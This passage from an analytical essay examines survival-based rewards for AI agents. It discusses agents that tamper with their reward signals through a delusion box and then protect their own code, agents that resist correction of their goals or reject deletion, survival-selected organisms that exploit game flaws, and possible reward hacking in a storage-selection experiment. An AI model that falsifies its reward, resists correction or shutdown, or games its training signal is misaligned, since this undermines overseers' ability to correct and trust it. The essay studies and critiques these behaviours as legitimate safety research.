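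Discounting removes this difficulty. With γ = 0.99, raising the hazard from zero to one in a million lowers the discounted alive time only from 100 to 99.99. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) applies discounting to logical requirements such as "always stay in this state" and shows that this makes an algorithm with a guarantee possible. An agent can learn to maximise the discounted quantity, but that quantity is no longer the probability of staying in the state forever.

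### The gap in the log-survival reward

Maximising the log-survival reward raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, but a policy with a higher bound can have a lower chance of survival. Suppose one policy sends a robot through an aisle whose condition varies, so that the robot's chance of surviving is 0.9 on half the days and 0.01 on the other half. Another policy gives it a chance of 0.2 every day.

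| | Varying aisle | Same risk every day |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of survival | 0.455 | 0.2 |
| Average log-survival | −2.36 | −1.61 |

The log-survival reward is higher for the policy with the same risk every day, although the robot is less than half as likely to survive under that policy as in the varying aisle. The varying aisle scores the same as a fixed survival chance of only 9.5 percent, because the logarithm weights very bad days heavily. The logarithm of the true chance, 0.455, is −0.79, so the bound is 1.57 too low. The gap disappears only if every trajectory gives the robot the same chance of survival.

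The two measures can differ greatly even when the hazard at each step is low, because small differences add up over a long run. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent per step on half the days and 0.1 percent on the others. The robot's overall chance of surviving a day of 1,000 steps is then about 18 percent, compared with less than 1 percent under a constant hazard of 0.5 percent. The log-survival total is still higher for the constant hazard, at −5.01 against −5.53.

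If each stage is exact, Yoshida's alternating algorithm never lowers the bound from one round to the next. This doesn't guarantee that the chance of survival never falls, because the gap between it and the bound can change too. His experiment doesn't show how large the gap was, because he didn't compare the agent with one that maximised the survival probability. A designer might welcome a reward that puts extra weight on avoiding very dangerous days, but that is a choice about risk and doesn't follow from wanting the robot to survive.

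### Death as missing probability

The comparisons so far concern how long an agent lives. An agent that also collects rewards while alive needs some value for being dead, and its designer can set that value without meaning to. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how this happens in AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It needs more computation than any real machine could perform, so it serves as an ideal case for studying what reward maximisation would lead to.

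AIXI's predictions can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one observation a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, leaving 0.1 unassigned. This happens because some of the programs it uses to make predictions stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. This seems a natural definition of death, since an agent that receives no more observations can take no more actions.

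They compare this with the more familiar death state, which the agent can't leave and where it receives the same reward at every step. They prove that the two are equivalent if that reward is zero. Moving the missing probability to a death state adds terms to the expected return, but each is multiplied by a reward of zero, so every policy has the same value as before. An agent that predicts in this way therefore behaves as if death had been assigned a value of zero.

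Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If its rewards are always negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available. Adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change an agent's behaviour when episodes don't end, but here the value of death stays at zero while the other rewards change. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The problem with constant bonuses and step penalties in the warehouse is an example of this effect.

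The theorem on positive rewards applies only when death is certain. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe action that earns 1 and a risky action that earns 2 but has a 50 percent chance of ending the agent's life before it collects the reward. The paper weights successive rewards by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. But if the risky action earned 4 instead of 2, always choosing it would be worth 4/3, and an agent with only positive rewards would accept a 50 percent chance of death at every step.

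Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability means death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A hypothesis that stops making predictions might be incomplete, and the missing probability would then represent ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent could respond to that ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation is zero reward forever, which has the same value as death.

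The two interpretations differ when the lowest possible reward is not 0. In the environment with the risky action, every reward is at least 1, so the worst continuation still earns 1 at each step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe policy. The agent's predictions and rewards haven't changed, but it now takes the risk because it doesn't treat the missing probability as death.

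Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards for AI safety. An agent that seeks its own death might destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself further. But they point out that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct.

### Why a log-survival agent might accept a risk of death

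The log-survival reward is never positive, so the value of death matters here too. The theorem on negative rewards doesn't apply directly, because certain death has a reward of minus infinity and no agent would choose it, but a partial risk of death can raise the return.

Suppose that death is worth 0, there is no discounting, and every step after the present one carries a hazard of one half. Let V be the expected return from the next step onwards, if the agent is still alive. Each such step earns log 0.5, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of facing another, so

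V = log 0.5 + 0.5V = −1.386.

If the agent takes no risk now, its present reward is 0 and its total is −1.386. If it accepts a 28 percent risk of death, it scores

log 0.72 + 0.72V = −0.329 − 0.998 = −1.327.

Accepting the risk gives a higher return because an agent that dies incurs no later penalties. A small risk of death h adds a penalty of about h now and reduces the expected later penalties by about h times their total. Taking some risk therefore raises the return whenever that total, L, is more than 1. The return is then highest when the agent's chance of surviving the present step is 1/L, which is 72 percent in this example and would be 10 percent if L were 10. The reward can therefore encourage an agent to take more risks when its prospects are already poor.

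An agent with good prospects has no such incentive. In Yoshida's grid, an agent that keeps its battery within three points of the ideal level loses at most 0.009 per step, or no more than 0.18 over its whole future with his discount factor of 0.95. That fits the trained agent's cautious behaviour. The incentive could have mattered early in training, when the agent still managed its battery badly.

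Whether it did depends on how the learner valued death, which Yoshida doesn't state. His derivation adds up the log-survival rewards over all T steps, including those after the agent might have died. Taking a risk now therefore can't avoid the later penalties, which count whether or not the agent dies. In his experiment, however, the episode ends at death, which would normally make death worth 0, as in the example. The learner would then be maximising a different quantity from the one he derived.

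A designer could follow the derivation more closely by letting the simulation continue after a death and still counting the penalties. This works when death is only a random draw in a program, but not when a robot has driven off a loading dock. The designer could also give death a negative value. If death were worth −1.386 in the example, the same as continuing, taking the 28 percent risk would score −1.715 and the agent would avoid it.

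Setting the reward after death to zero may not be enough if the objective contains other terms. Milosevic and colleagues' algorithms also penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy. In one version, a modelled death ends these penalties, so the agent avoids any later ones by dying. In the other, death stops the task reward but the penalties continue. In the first version, dropping a constant term can change which policy is best, even though designers can safely drop the same term from the standard algorithm.

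### Putting a price on death

A large penalty for dying seems an easy way to fix these problems, and Kolobov and colleagues' work on dead ends shows how it can make an agent choose a safer route. Suppose an agent can take a route that costs 1 but leads to a dead end half the time, or a route that costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If a dead end adds a penalty of 4, both routes have an expected cost of 3, although one fails half the time. Any higher penalty favours the safe route.

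Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has a threshold penalty. Above it, the best policies are exactly those that first maximise the probability of success and then minimise cost. Below it, a policy can have the lowest expected cost and still have an arbitrarily low chance of success. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but found it easy to guess in practice. A penalty of 500 gave the right policy in all of their test problems, and solving the problems this way was at least ten times faster than treating the penalty as infinite.

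A finite penalty can also make a living agent appear worse off than a dead one. Imagine a state with a small chance ε of reaching the goal. If the only available action costs ε(D + 1), where D is the penalty, the expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

This is more than D, so the agent would do better in the dead end than in a state from which it might still succeed. Raising D doesn't help, because the difference is always ε. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up and incur D whenever the cost of continuing would be at least D. That makes sense for one of their examples, someone who might miss an expensive concert in another city and can decide not to go. For a robot whose dead end is its own destruction, giving up would mean treating a bad enough situation as no better than destruction.

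### Learning about death from a life without one

Even if a designer has settled the value of death, the agent still needs to know how likely death is. An agent that learns during a single life can't revise its estimates after its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that this systematically affects AIXI's predictions. They compare the true environment with a safe version that has no deaths but is otherwise the same. Each time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, the safe version gains weight relative to the true one.

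For example, suppose a robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that its work is safe and that its work carries a hazard of 10 percent per step.

| Steps survived | Probability that the work is dangerous | Estimated hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Martin and colleagues show that, as AIXI goes on living, its estimated chance of dying through the actions it takes approaches zero, whatever the true hazard. A robot that estimates its risk this way makes the same estimate after surviving 50 steps whether its work is safe or dangerous. As AIXI survives more risks, it becomes more confident that it is safe, and its behaviour moves further from that of an agent that knew the true hazard.

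This doesn't mean that the robot is reasoning badly. Surviving 50 steps is evidence of safety, because a robot facing a 10 percent per-step hazard would do so only about once in 200 attempts. Most robots in the dangerous environment die before they become so confident, but the few that survive will act on an estimate that is about 200 times too low. A designer who studies only the robots still running after a long trial will make the same error.

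AIXI can go on believing that it could die. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and another is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence against its belief that jumping would be fatal. It lowers its estimate of danger only for risks it has taken and survived.

Ordinary training largely avoids this problem because the algorithm continues after each death. The problem returns when a machine has to learn alone over months, the case that concerns Yoshida. Such a machine would need to learn what can kill it from the deaths of others or from its designer.

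### The defenders' reply

People who see survival as an agent's basic reward can accept all these examples and reply that they show only that the problem was incompletely specified. Once the designer has stated a horizon, a model of the hazard and a value for death, the agent has a definite quantity to maximise. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, gives an example from intensive care, where the aim is to choose treatments that maximise a patient's probability of surviving the stay.

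In this method, Q(s, a) is the probability that a patient in state s survives the stay after treatment a and the best possible treatment from then on. If h(s, a) is the hazard at the next step, then

Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × E[ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the patient's next state and the maximum is over the next treatments a′. The value is 1 when the patient leaves intensive care and 0 when the patient dies. The survival probability takes the place of the discount factor, so an existing Q-learning algorithm needs very little change. There is no logarithm and therefore no gap. The two policies with overall survival chances of 0.455 and 0.2 would receive exactly those values.

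Nanayakkara tested the method on hospital records from 18,472 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,828 died. One neural network learned to estimate the hazard in each hour, and another used these estimates to learn Q. For comparison, Nanayakkara trained a standard algorithm with a reward of +1 for release and −1 for death, then rescaled both sets of values to between 0 and 1. The new method's values clearly separated patients who survived from those who didn't. The standard algorithm gave a median value above 0.75 even to patients in the last 24 hours before death.

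This supports the reply, because the values reflected the patients' condition better when the algorithm worked with survival probabilities directly. But Nanayakkara doesn't claim that the learned treatments were better than those of doctors or earlier algorithms. The values also depend on the accuracy of the hazard model. Deaths made up just 0.07 percent of the recorded states, so Nanayakkara trained the model on deaths much more often than they occurred. Without a correction, the model will probably overestimate the hazard, and Q will not be an accurate probability.

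The idea of survival helps more with some of the three choices than with others. The hazard is a fact about the environment, so a designer can estimate it if enough patients or robots have died in similar conditions. But the designer must partly decide what counts as death. Nanayakkara excludes patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care, and acknowledges that sepsis survivors face a high risk of readmission and a shorter life expectancy. Giving every release a value of 1 treats a patient who will soon return the same as one who has fully recovered.

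If the agent's only aim is to be alive at a fixed horizon, the designer can assign any two numbers to survival and death, provided survival gets the higher one, because the ranking of policies stays the same. The choice of numbers matters once the agent also receives rewards or penalties along the way. The designer of a delivery robot, for example, must decide how many parcels are worth a 1 percent risk of losing the robot, and can't work that out from the goal of survival alone.

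The horizon is the choice that a survival reward constrains least. Intensive care has a natural horizon because every stay ends in release or death. An autonomous robot has no equivalent, and leaving the horizon out can make the problem unsolvable. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Without discounting, waiting one more step always increases the reward, so no policy is best, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Nanayakkara's proof that the method has a single solution also depends on a condition of this kind, that the hazard stays above some positive minimum until the patient leaves.

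For the warehouse robot, surviving could mean lasting until closing time or lasting for ten years. Draining the battery almost completely every day might be the best way to last until closing time, but it might also wear out the battery before the ten years are up. The designer has to choose between these aims based on what the robot is for.

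## Whether the signal can be satisfied without real survival

An agent can earn a survival reward without surviving in the sense its designer intended. Besides a horizon and a value for death, training needs a check that the agent is alive, such as a battery gauge or a test that a program is running. The check might track something that continues after the agent stops working, or the agent might be able to change the reading. Choosing a check also means deciding what has to persist for the agent to count as alive.

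### An agent replaced by an updated copy

Suppose a neural network controls the warehouse robot. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what the robot does. At noon, halfway through the 1,000-step day, the operator stops the program, archives the old weights and installs new ones trained on more recent data. The operator then restarts the robot with the same code, map and delivery records. If the robot earns one point per step of survival, its score depends on whether the noon update counts as death.

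| What has to persist | Points for the day | Conduct the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| The code | 1,000 | Allowing this update but preventing changes to the code |
| The weights in use | 500 | Preventing the update |
| The memory | 1,000 | Allowing the update if the records carry over |
| The running process | 500 | Preventing every restart, even for maintenance |
| A copy of the weights, stored anywhere | 1,000 | Protecting the archive |
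| A successor that does the same job | 1,000 | Helping to install the new version |

The reward is easiest to satisfy if any stored copy counts as survival. A robot whose weights are archived then survives even when its battery is flat, so it has no reason to charge. Requiring the same weights to stay in use avoids this, but learning changes the weights, so every update would count as a death. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, argues that an agent should keep its identity over time but must also be able to change. It distinguishes continuity within one session from persistence across sessions, and suggests that an observer should be able to recognise the agent by its behaviour in both cases. By that test, an updated robot survives if it behaves enough like the old one, but a different agent that imitated the old one well would also pass.

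An agent can gain memories without ceasing to exist, but its memory is easy to tamper with. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. Checking that the robot still has delivery records wouldn't show that they are the right ones.

If a successor counts, the robot needs a way to judge which programs qualify. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, describe a framework in which an agent treats its future versions like any other part of the environment and must convince itself that they behave well before switching to them. A robot that worked this way would have a reason to inspect the noon update before helping to install it.

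Recent work on language models gives no single answer. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's identity can be coherently defined in many ways, including as one running instance, the model or the persona it presents. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) considers whether an agent migrates or dies when someone replaces its model, and concludes that its identity, memory and own software must persist but the model need not. By that standard, the noon update would be a migration. The proposal also covers who may authorise a successor, because an agent free to choose its own successor could name almost any program and count as alive.

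The choice may already affect what models write about themselves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained versions of five models to identify with different things, such as their weights or a single running instance. Versions trained to see themselves as an agent with several components rejected deletion of their parameters in 19 to 70 percent of responses. In four of the five models, the version trained to identify with its weights did so more often. These figures describe written responses, so they are weak evidence about what an agent would do.

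A check can also miss a change of identity. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found experimentally that an agent could resume an apparently normal conversation while identifying itself as the underlying model or software rather than the persona its developers had deployed. A survival reward based only on whether the conversation continued would have counted this as survival.

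### Agents that can alter their own inputs

A battery gauge may stick at full by accident, but a capable agent might also falsify its gauge on purpose. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with agents based on AIXI, the theoretical reward-maximiser. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. With each action, the agent also gives the box a program that can change any observation, including the reward, before it reaches the agent.

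Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent adds them up over a fixed number of future steps. A box that always outputs 1 therefore gives the highest possible return. The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let P be its estimate of the probability that it does, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects in such a world if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), because the reward can't exceed 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will use the box, at the latest, when

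P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent starts using the box once it is about 67 percent sure the box exists. Similarly, a warehouse robot rewarded for a full battery could get more reward by setting its gauge to full than by charging.

Up to this point the agent has nothing to lose, because nothing can change its program. Ring and Orseau then place the program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They define a survival agent as one that tries to maximise a utility that is 1 at every step on which its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise.

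The argument that a reward-maximiser comes to behave exactly like a survival agent uses a simplified case with only two possible programs: the original agent, and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box that sets the reward output zero. The original program does best by setting the box to 1, so it receives 1 at every step while it is running. If the environment installs the simpleton, the reward is 0 from then on. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also the survival agent's utility. Two optimal agents with the same utility and horizon will choose the same actions.

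Tampering also increases what the agent has to lose. If the robot counts its rewards over the next 100 steps and earns 0.5 per step from deliveries, it would lose 50 points by losing its program. Once it has set its reward to 1 per step, it would lose 100. Deliveries no longer affect the reward, so the robot can lose points only if something changes or stops its program. Tampering can therefore lead the robot to make real efforts to survive, but those efforts protect its program rather than the work it was meant to do.

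The argument assumes an optimal agent that already knows its environment, although Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to eventually behave similarly. It also assumes that the agent can still receive true information about the world alongside the false reward, so it can see threats to its code. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" because they don't have full proofs.

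An agent designed to survive can become too cautious to survive well. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. After enough experience of this, the survival agent never takes the action again. If the action later became safe, the agent would not find out, even if it needed the action to avoid some other danger.

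The survival agent in this model can't deceive itself about its code, because that information doesn't pass through the box. A real robot would need a program or sensor to check its own code, and that check could also be wrong. Ring and Orseau prefer an agent that seeks knowledge, which has no reason to keep using the box because the box can only show it what it has already chosen to see. Seeking knowledge may suit a general-purpose AI, but a designer would still need a way to reward a robot for keeping its battery charged.

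### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes a way to avoid the delusion box. The agent learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the state of that model. The robot's utility would depend on the battery's charge in its model rather than on the gauge reading. If the robot has learned that changing the gauge doesn't charge the battery, it would gain no utility by doing so.

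One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would keep its sensors working. A variable in the environment is randomly set to true or false every four steps, and the agent earns a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to override its sensor, it can only guess, and it averages 0.5.

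This incentive depends on the world being partly unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a completely deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it would place no extra value on working sensors. He argues from two small examples and doesn't claim a general proof. The agent also needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

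Hibbard's method can stop a robot from confusing the gauge with the battery, but the designer still has to specify in advance what the agent should look for in its model. A battery is fairly easy to describe. If the utility depends on the agent's own survival, however, the designer must decide whether "the agent" means its code, its memory or a successor, and the noon update raises the same difficulties as before.

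Hibbard also proves that his agent won't rewrite its utility function if it changes itself only for a definite improvement and the environment can't read or write its program. The second condition rules out the situation in which Ring and Orseau's agent learns to protect its code.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that how an agent responds to possible changes to itself depends on how it evaluates the future. An agent that evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step does best by adopting one that gives everything the maximum score. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving that score, although it might instead be indifferent to being shut down. An agent that evaluates the future with its present utility function, and understands how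 changes would affect its behaviour, makes only harmless changes to itself. But it also resists its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its utility function.

Either kind of robot could therefore respond wrongly to the noon update. The first would favor an update that made every battery level seem perfect. The second would refuse that update, but it would also refuse one that repaired a badly written goal.

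### Games with a badly defined death

Selection by survival has no numerical reward that an agent could falsify, but an agent can still survive without doing what the designer wanted. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tested selection by survival on simulated robots and Atari games. Their "organisms" are small neural networks living in a row of cells. At each time step, an organism has a chance of placing a copy of itself, with small random changes, in a neighbouring cell if that cell is empty. Cells become empty when organisms die, and organisms that live longer tend to leave more copies.

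In the pole-balancing task, an organism died when its pole tipped too far. The first 200 organisms survived for about 100 steps on average. Shortly after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled all 32 cells. They survived by balancing, as intended, but the results in the games were less predictable.

| Game | What counted as death | How the organisms survived |
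|---|---|---|
| Boxing, first version | The opponent takes the lead | Stayed ahead but avoided reaching 100 points, which would end the match |
| Boxing, second version | The opponent lands one punch | Punched from a corner, which kept the opponent from throwing a punch |
| Pong | The opponent scores a point | Held the paddle where the opponent always returned the ball |
| Space Invaders | The game ends | Left one alien alive and dodged its shots |

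The Pong organisms could live forever without scoring a point, because their opponent had a flaw that never changed. They really were surviving by the definition they had been given, but their designers had used survival to stand for playing well. In Space Invaders and the first Boxing game, winning ended the organism's life, so selection favoured players that didn't win too soon.

Schmidgall and Hays reduced such exploits by adding a form of hunger to Pong, so that an organism also died if it went too long without scoring. These organisms still exploited the opponent by bouncing the ball off the side of the paddle, but they scored as many points as possible without conceding any. In the tank game BattleZone, organisms that only had to survive drove around avoiding the enemy. When they had to destroy vehicles to avoid starving, they destroyed a median of 102 per game.

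Hunger didn't always produce the intended behaviour either. A simulated robot arm that gained energy by reaching targets learned to spin rapidly through every possible target position. When movement also used energy, it returned to slow, precise reaching. The designers still had to notice the unwanted behaviour and change the rules, much as they would with a hand-made reward. Schmidgall and Hays describe the first solution they obtained for each task, so their results don't show how often such exploits occur.

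In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII released software that learned from a recording of human play which values in a game's memory tended to rise, then searched for button presses that made them rise. It played Tetris badly, and when the next piece was about to end the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Murphy hadn't rewarded it for surviving. If he had, whether pausing counted as a longer life would have depended on what he counted as a step. An alive bonus for every video frame before "game over" would favour pausing, but a bonus for each piece placed would not, because no pieces fall while the game is paused.

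### Selection by storage space

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for selection by survival. They say that their training method makes proxy optimisation impossible. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, such as the number of times a robot visits its charger when the goal is to keep it running. They argue that a strategy that exploits the signal without helping the agent persist eliminates itself, because it uses up a resource needed for later training.

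The agent is a language model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5, working in a simulated network of computers. Each round has these steps:

1. The model writes code to explore the system.
2. It lists strategies for gaining storage space, based on what it found.
3. It writes code to carry out one of the strategies, and the system runs it.
4. The software around the model measures the change in the space available to it.

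Storage represents survival because data with more backups tends to last longer, and backups take up space. A round passes when the change in storage space, ΔR, is positive. The training examples are all the prompts and responses from passing rounds. After collecting 4,500 examples, the researchers add 500 from an older programming dataset and train the next version to reproduce them all. That version then continues the search.

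Dodgson and colleagues ran three lineages of 13 versions each, all starting from the same model. Up to version 5, each lineage trained on all its own earlier data. After that, Terese continued to use all its earlier data, Miri used only its three most recent datasets, and Katalin used three datasets from the best-performing earlier versions. The table shows the percentage of total space that selected versions freed, averaged over three separate tests of 100 rounds.

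| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 11 | Version 12 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 3.1 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| Miri | 3.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Katalin | 4.3 | 8.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

The method clearly improved the models at this task. Terese's version 13 freed about five times as much space as its version 1, and Miri's more than twice as much. The skill also carried over to Windows, where the original model freed 3.6 percent of the space and Terese's version 13 freed 15.7 percent. Scores on a general coding test fell only slightly. However, most of Terese's gain came from the first round of training, and its score stayed near 13 percent from version 3 to version 9, so the results fall short of the indefinite improvement that Dodgson and colleagues suggest.

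They attribute Katalin's collapse to choosing data for peak performance. They think the lineage kept strategies that had worked well in particular conditions but lost the more basic skills needed to combine them. This is plausible, but there was only one lineage for each training rule. By version 5, the lineages had also drifted far apart even though they had all followed the same rule, so chance alone can produce large differences.

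The collapse is also less clearly a continuing decline than Dodgson and colleagues suggest. Versions 12 and 13 list the same three source datasets, and each version starts again from the original model, so version 13 looks more like a second attempt at version 12 than a further decline. The researchers also describe Katalin's selection rule in two ways, once by how much of the code ran and once by how much space it gained. Neither ranking, applied to their published figures, selects the datasets listed for version 12.

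### Whether the method rules out a proxy

One advantage of the measurement is that code gains no space if it looks impressive but doesn't work, so the model can't succeed just by persuading a judge. This supports using practical tests in training, but it is far from enough to show that proxy optimisation is impossible.

Besides the survival signal, the model had a prompt telling it that its goal was to discover and free up space for future backups. The untrained model was therefore already following this instruction, and selection made it better at doing so. The results don't show what selection would have produced without the stated goal.

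Storage space was also a proxy for survival. More space would make an agent more likely to survive only if it was used to store copies of the agent, and if the agent would disappear without those copies. Dodgson and colleagues report no lineage that ended because it lacked space. When Katalin's version 12 freed little more than half as much space as version 11, the researchers still trained a version 13. They decided which models continued, as in any other training programme.

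The treatment of damage weakens the argument further. A model kept working in one simulated network until it had taken as much space as it could or had made the network unusable. The software then supplied a new network. An agent whose only copy was on the old network would have died at this point, but the model carried on. A strategy that gained space and later wrecked the system could therefore still enter the training data, because the damage didn't affect the model that continued.

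First-attempt failures are the most direct evidence of a gap between the signal and what a designer might want. When the model's code produced an error, the model received the error message and up to three chances to correct it. In the runs that generated training data, Terese's success rate on first attempts rose from 11 to 55 percent by version 3, then fell to zero at version 6 and stayed there. From version 6 onwards, Katalin's was also zero and Miri's varied between zero and 19 percent. Meanwhile, the share of Terese's code that eventually ran rose from 21 to 85 percent.

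Dodgson and colleagues interpret this as learning: the models discovered that failing on purpose gave them useful error messages and extra turns in which to explore. They call this meta-learning because the models had improved at finding out what works, without being instructed to. On this reading, a failed first attempt is worthwhile because it carries no penalty and may help the model gain more space later.

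The training rule suggests a simpler explanation. When a round gained space, every response in it received equal credit, including the failed attempts, so the next version learned to reproduce those failures along with the code that finally worked. The habit could spread this way even if the error messages gave the model no extra information.

Two results make the learning explanation harder to accept as it stands. Katalin's last two versions also failed every first attempt, yet they freed much less space than earlier versions, so failing first didn't guarantee good results. Terese's version 11 never succeeded at the first attempt while generating training data, but it did so 35 percent of the time in the separate tests. A strategy fixed in the model's weights should have appeared in both settings. Dodgson and colleagues don't report giving models extra turns without requiring an error, a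 test that would help distinguish between the explanations.

Whether the failures count as reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. If gaining space is all that matters, they may be harmless or even useful. If every attempt uses electricity or risks damaging the system, they have a drawback that the measurement does not capture. (An agent that paid for its own computing would bear some of the cost.) Either explanation means that the models adapted to the software that gave them extra turns as well as to the storage system. Dodgson and colleagues do not report testing a model that could alter the measurement itself, as Ring and Orseau's agent could.

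### An experiment to settle the claim

A fair test would make the agents depend on the storage they gain. In a closed simulation, researchers could keep each agent's weights, memory and training records on the system it works on. An agent that ran out of space or wrecked the system would permanently lose these files, and its lineage would end. Every attempt at writing code, successful or not, would use a little space. The prompt would not mention storage or survival.

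The researchers would then add a flaw: a storage meter whose reading agents could raise without gaining any space. An independent record, which the agents could neither see nor change, would track the real amount of space. In one group, the researchers would use the meter reading to choose which behaviour to keep for training. In the other, each lineage would continue training only on what its surviving files contained, whatever the meter showed. Since the three original lineages diverged even under identical training, each group would need many more lineages, perhaps 20.

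If Dodgson and colleagues are right, tampering should spread in the first group and die out in the second, while some honest lineages survive. The researchers should also vary the delay between tampering and the loss of files it causes. A short delay gives selection a good chance to remove the exploit, but with a long one, tampering could spread through every lineage before any of them lost files. Bailey's coin-collecting populations with fixed rewards died out in much this way. If the lineages here did the same, selection would have eliminated them without preventing the exploit, and the claim that proxy optimisation is impossible would be false.

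Experiments with more groups could test why the models failed at their first attempts. One group would receive extra turns whether or not its code produced an error. If the models had been failing because errors gave them more time and information, this group's first-attempt success should recover, because it could explore without failing. Another group would train on the same successful rounds with the failed attempts removed. If success recovered only in that group, the models had probably been copying their own mistakes.

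## Whether an agent under pressure to survive keeps to its task

An agent can stay alive in the sense its designer intended and still do its job badly. A warehouse robot with a weak battery might turn down a delivery it could have completed. It might also take a dangerous shortcut because it expects to run out of charge soon anyway and has little to lose. Neither behavior requires a survival reward, since a robot that stops can't earn any more reward.

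### An agent that stops when its budget runs out

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent whose budget rises and falls with the rewards it earns. If the budget is b and the next reward is R, the new budget is

b + max(−b, R).

The agent stops when its budget reaches zero, and a loss cannot take the budget any lower. Its only aim is to earn as much as possible over a fixed number of rounds, but the stopping rule changes its choices. The rule encourages caution because stopping early forfeits later rewards. It also encourages risk through limited liability, the protection that shareholders have when a company fails, since the agent never bears the part of a loss that exceeds its budget.

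One example is an AI assistant whose budget is the remaining patience of the person it is helping. A satisfied person adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible results | Average reward | Average for an agent with 10 points left |
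|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With 10 points left, the agent loses the same amount whether the person is dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. If this is the last round, the agent does best with the extreme answer, but the person, who bears the full consequences, would be better off with the moderate one.

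The same agent can become too cautious when it has a long future. Suppose for simplicity that the later rounds are worth V points to an agent that is still running, whatever its budget. Asking is then worth 1 + V, the moderate answer 8 + 0.9V and the extreme answer 9 + 0.95V. Asking becomes the best choice once V exceeds 160, which is about 23 more rounds at 7 points each. The agent switches directly from the extreme answer to asking, and never gives the moderate answer. Someone who bore every loss in full and could start a new agent at any time would always want the moderate answer. Someone who would lose the service when the agent stopped would want some of the same caution, but would still care how large a disaster was.

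Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these effects. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward. The budget is large enough if it could absorb the worst result in every remaining round, which takes just over 1,000 points for an assistant with ten rounds left. An agent with a very small budget and almost no time left compares actions by their good results, weighted by probability, and ignores how bad the bad ones are.

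The result on caution concerns an action that always gives the best chance of surviving the next step. An agent with a small budget will choose it if

β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max.

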